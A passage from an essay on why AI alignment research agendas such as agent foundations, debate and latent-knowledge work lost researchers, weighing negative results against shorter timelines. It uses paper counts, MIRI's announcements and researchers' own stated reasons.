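An agenda can also shrink because newcomers choose other work. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, published a post in February 2023 on why he was not working on debate, latent knowledge or two other approaches. His main reason was that he thought a system able to come up with important new ideas would have to choose its own lines of thought in pursuit of goals. Such a system might be dangerous before anyone could use it in a debate, so he preferred to work on how to give it good motives. He did not feel strongly that others should stop working on the four approaches.

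Byrnes's objection depends on his forecast about AI, not on obfuscated arguments or the counterexamples to ARC's proposals. He would have the same reason to work on something else even if someone found a perfect debate protocol. If his forecast turned out to be wrong, that reason would disappear, but the formal obstacles would be just as serious.

McGrath raised more practical objections to work on latent knowledge in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought most attempts to solve the problem were not particularly useful and often reinvented existing interpretability methods. If he worked on it himself, he would look for a tractable version, such as extracting new scientific knowledge from AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He also named debate as one of the most exciting conceptual ideas he had seen, despite its known obstacle.

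Language models gave newcomers another reason to choose experiments over theory. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) observes that research based on or motivated by experiments has come to dominate the field. Much of it uses language models, because they are the most generally capable systems and seem the most suitable for learning about alignment. New researchers in 2013 had no such systems to study, but by 2023 anyone with a modest budget could test an idea on a language model within days. A theorem about idealised agents might take years to prove and still not apply to these models.

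### Counting papers

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro, measured the shift towards experiments as part of a study of how AI safety research treats racism. Language models classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The approximate numbers behind these percentages are easy to work out:

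| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Agent foundations papers | 6 | 8 |
| Agent foundations as a share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations as a share of all papers | 0.09% | 0.04% |

The number of agent foundations papers rose from six to eight. Their share of safety papers fell sharply because the number of safety papers grew 38-fold, mostly through work on interpretability, attacks on language models and alignment training. The additional safety papers could all have come from people who had never worked on agent foundations. The agent foundations share of all accepted papers also roughly halved, but these counts are too small to show a trend.

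The starting figure is also uncertain because it rests on only 34 safety papers from 2020. Reclassifying one would move the share by three percentage points, and Silva warns that the figures are unstable for years with fewer than 50. The models read only titles and abstracts. When a second model repeated part of the work, its classifications often differed from the first model's on which papers were really motivated by safety.

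More seriously for this purpose, the study covers only the main programmes of ten conferences. It leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and blog posts, where MIRI and ARC published most of their work. MIRI also kept much of its research secret from 2018 on. The whole agent foundations team could have left, or doubled in size, without changing these numbers much. Even a complete count of papers would not show why anyone left.

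### Two comparisons

MIRI's programme with no published negative results ended sooner than the one that had them, the opposite of what we would expect if negative results were what ended programmes. MIRI gave up on its secret programme of 2017 in less than four years, although nobody had published a theorem or counterexample against it. Agent foundations lasted until 2024, despite the Löbian obstacle from 2013 and the shutdown failures from 2015. Soares and Yudkowsky gave much the same reason for losing hope in both: progress was too slow for the time left. Since that reason was enough to end the secret programme, a theorem is not needed to explain the end of agent foundations.

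The comparison is limited because outsiders cannot check whether the secret programme met a formal obstacle, and Soares considered flaws in the theory as one possible explanation. The secret programme was also the larger effort and the one its leaders cared about most, so they may have judged it sooner and more strictly.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is a clearer case of an effort that ended for other reasons. The company set it up in 2023 to try to solve alignment in four years. It broke up within a year, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety.

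By contrast, research on debate continued despite a serious negative result. Irving and others went on to design protocols that could handle obfuscated arguments. The obstacle gave these theorists a reason to work on debate because it was a precise problem to solve. Most of them, however, were not the people who had discovered it. The result had led that group to leave. Barnes was still commenting on new protocols in 2025 but had not gone back to working on them.

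The difference may come from what each group wanted debate to do. Barnes and Christiano had hoped it would let people check almost any argument, and the obstacle prevented much of that. Someone who would be satisfied with a way to check robust arguments had less reason to leave.

### How much the negative results mattered

The argument that negative results did drive people away can start from MIRI's own explanation. "Too slow" is a judgement about difficulty as well as time, so short timelines alone do not explain the decision. A researcher who expects advanced AI in nine years can carry on if they think alignment will take five, but has good reason to try something else if they think it will take fifty.

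In the discussion under Bourgon's post, for example, one commenter thought that researchers might solve technical alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, and that very few people had yet tried original approaches. This commenter had about the same amount of time in mind as MIRI's median researcher, and wanted more people to do foundational research. Soares and Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought that people should find ways to enhance human cognition before attempting technical alignment, and a few extra years would not have changed their minds.

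MIRI's estimate of how hard alignment is came partly from negative results. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a LessWrong post, reprints parts of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the supplement, MIRI held workshops on the shutdown problem with mathematicians of various kinds, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody found a really good solution. The person who posted the extracts recalls that an earlier draft called the technical intuitions from this work the real reason MIRI was unusually confident that alignment is hard. If that is accurate, the failure to solve the shutdown problem contributed to MIRI's departure from research.

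The dates make this account less convincing. MIRI published its failed attempts at the shutdown problem in 2015, but it had not despaired by 2018. That year Soares was excited about its new, secret research programme, and wrote that some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually open a way to attack the whole list of basic alignment problems. Between then and 2023, the programme failed and language models improved much faster than many people had expected. In its 2020 and 2024 announcements, MIRI mentioned slow progress, short timelines and new political opportunities, but not Löb's theorem or the shutdown button.

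The explanation that gives the shutdown work a central role appeared after the decision, in a supplement to a book that argues for halting AI development. Presenting the pessimism behind the book as the result of technical research would strengthen that argument. This account of the pessimism may well be accurate, but a list of failed attempts is also easier to explain to readers than a gradual loss of hope. The supplement says that the area has not been fully explored, and that the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory. On that evidence alone, the sensible response might have been to recruit more mathematicians.

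The second account therefore seems to fit the institutional departures better. The negative results probably helped convince MIRI's leaders that alignment was hard, but they had known about those results for years before they left. The arrival of capable language models convinced them that there was no time to keep trying. The evidence favours the first account more for changes of topic within a career. Barnes and Christiano dropped their debate experiments because of a specific obstacle, and said so the same month.
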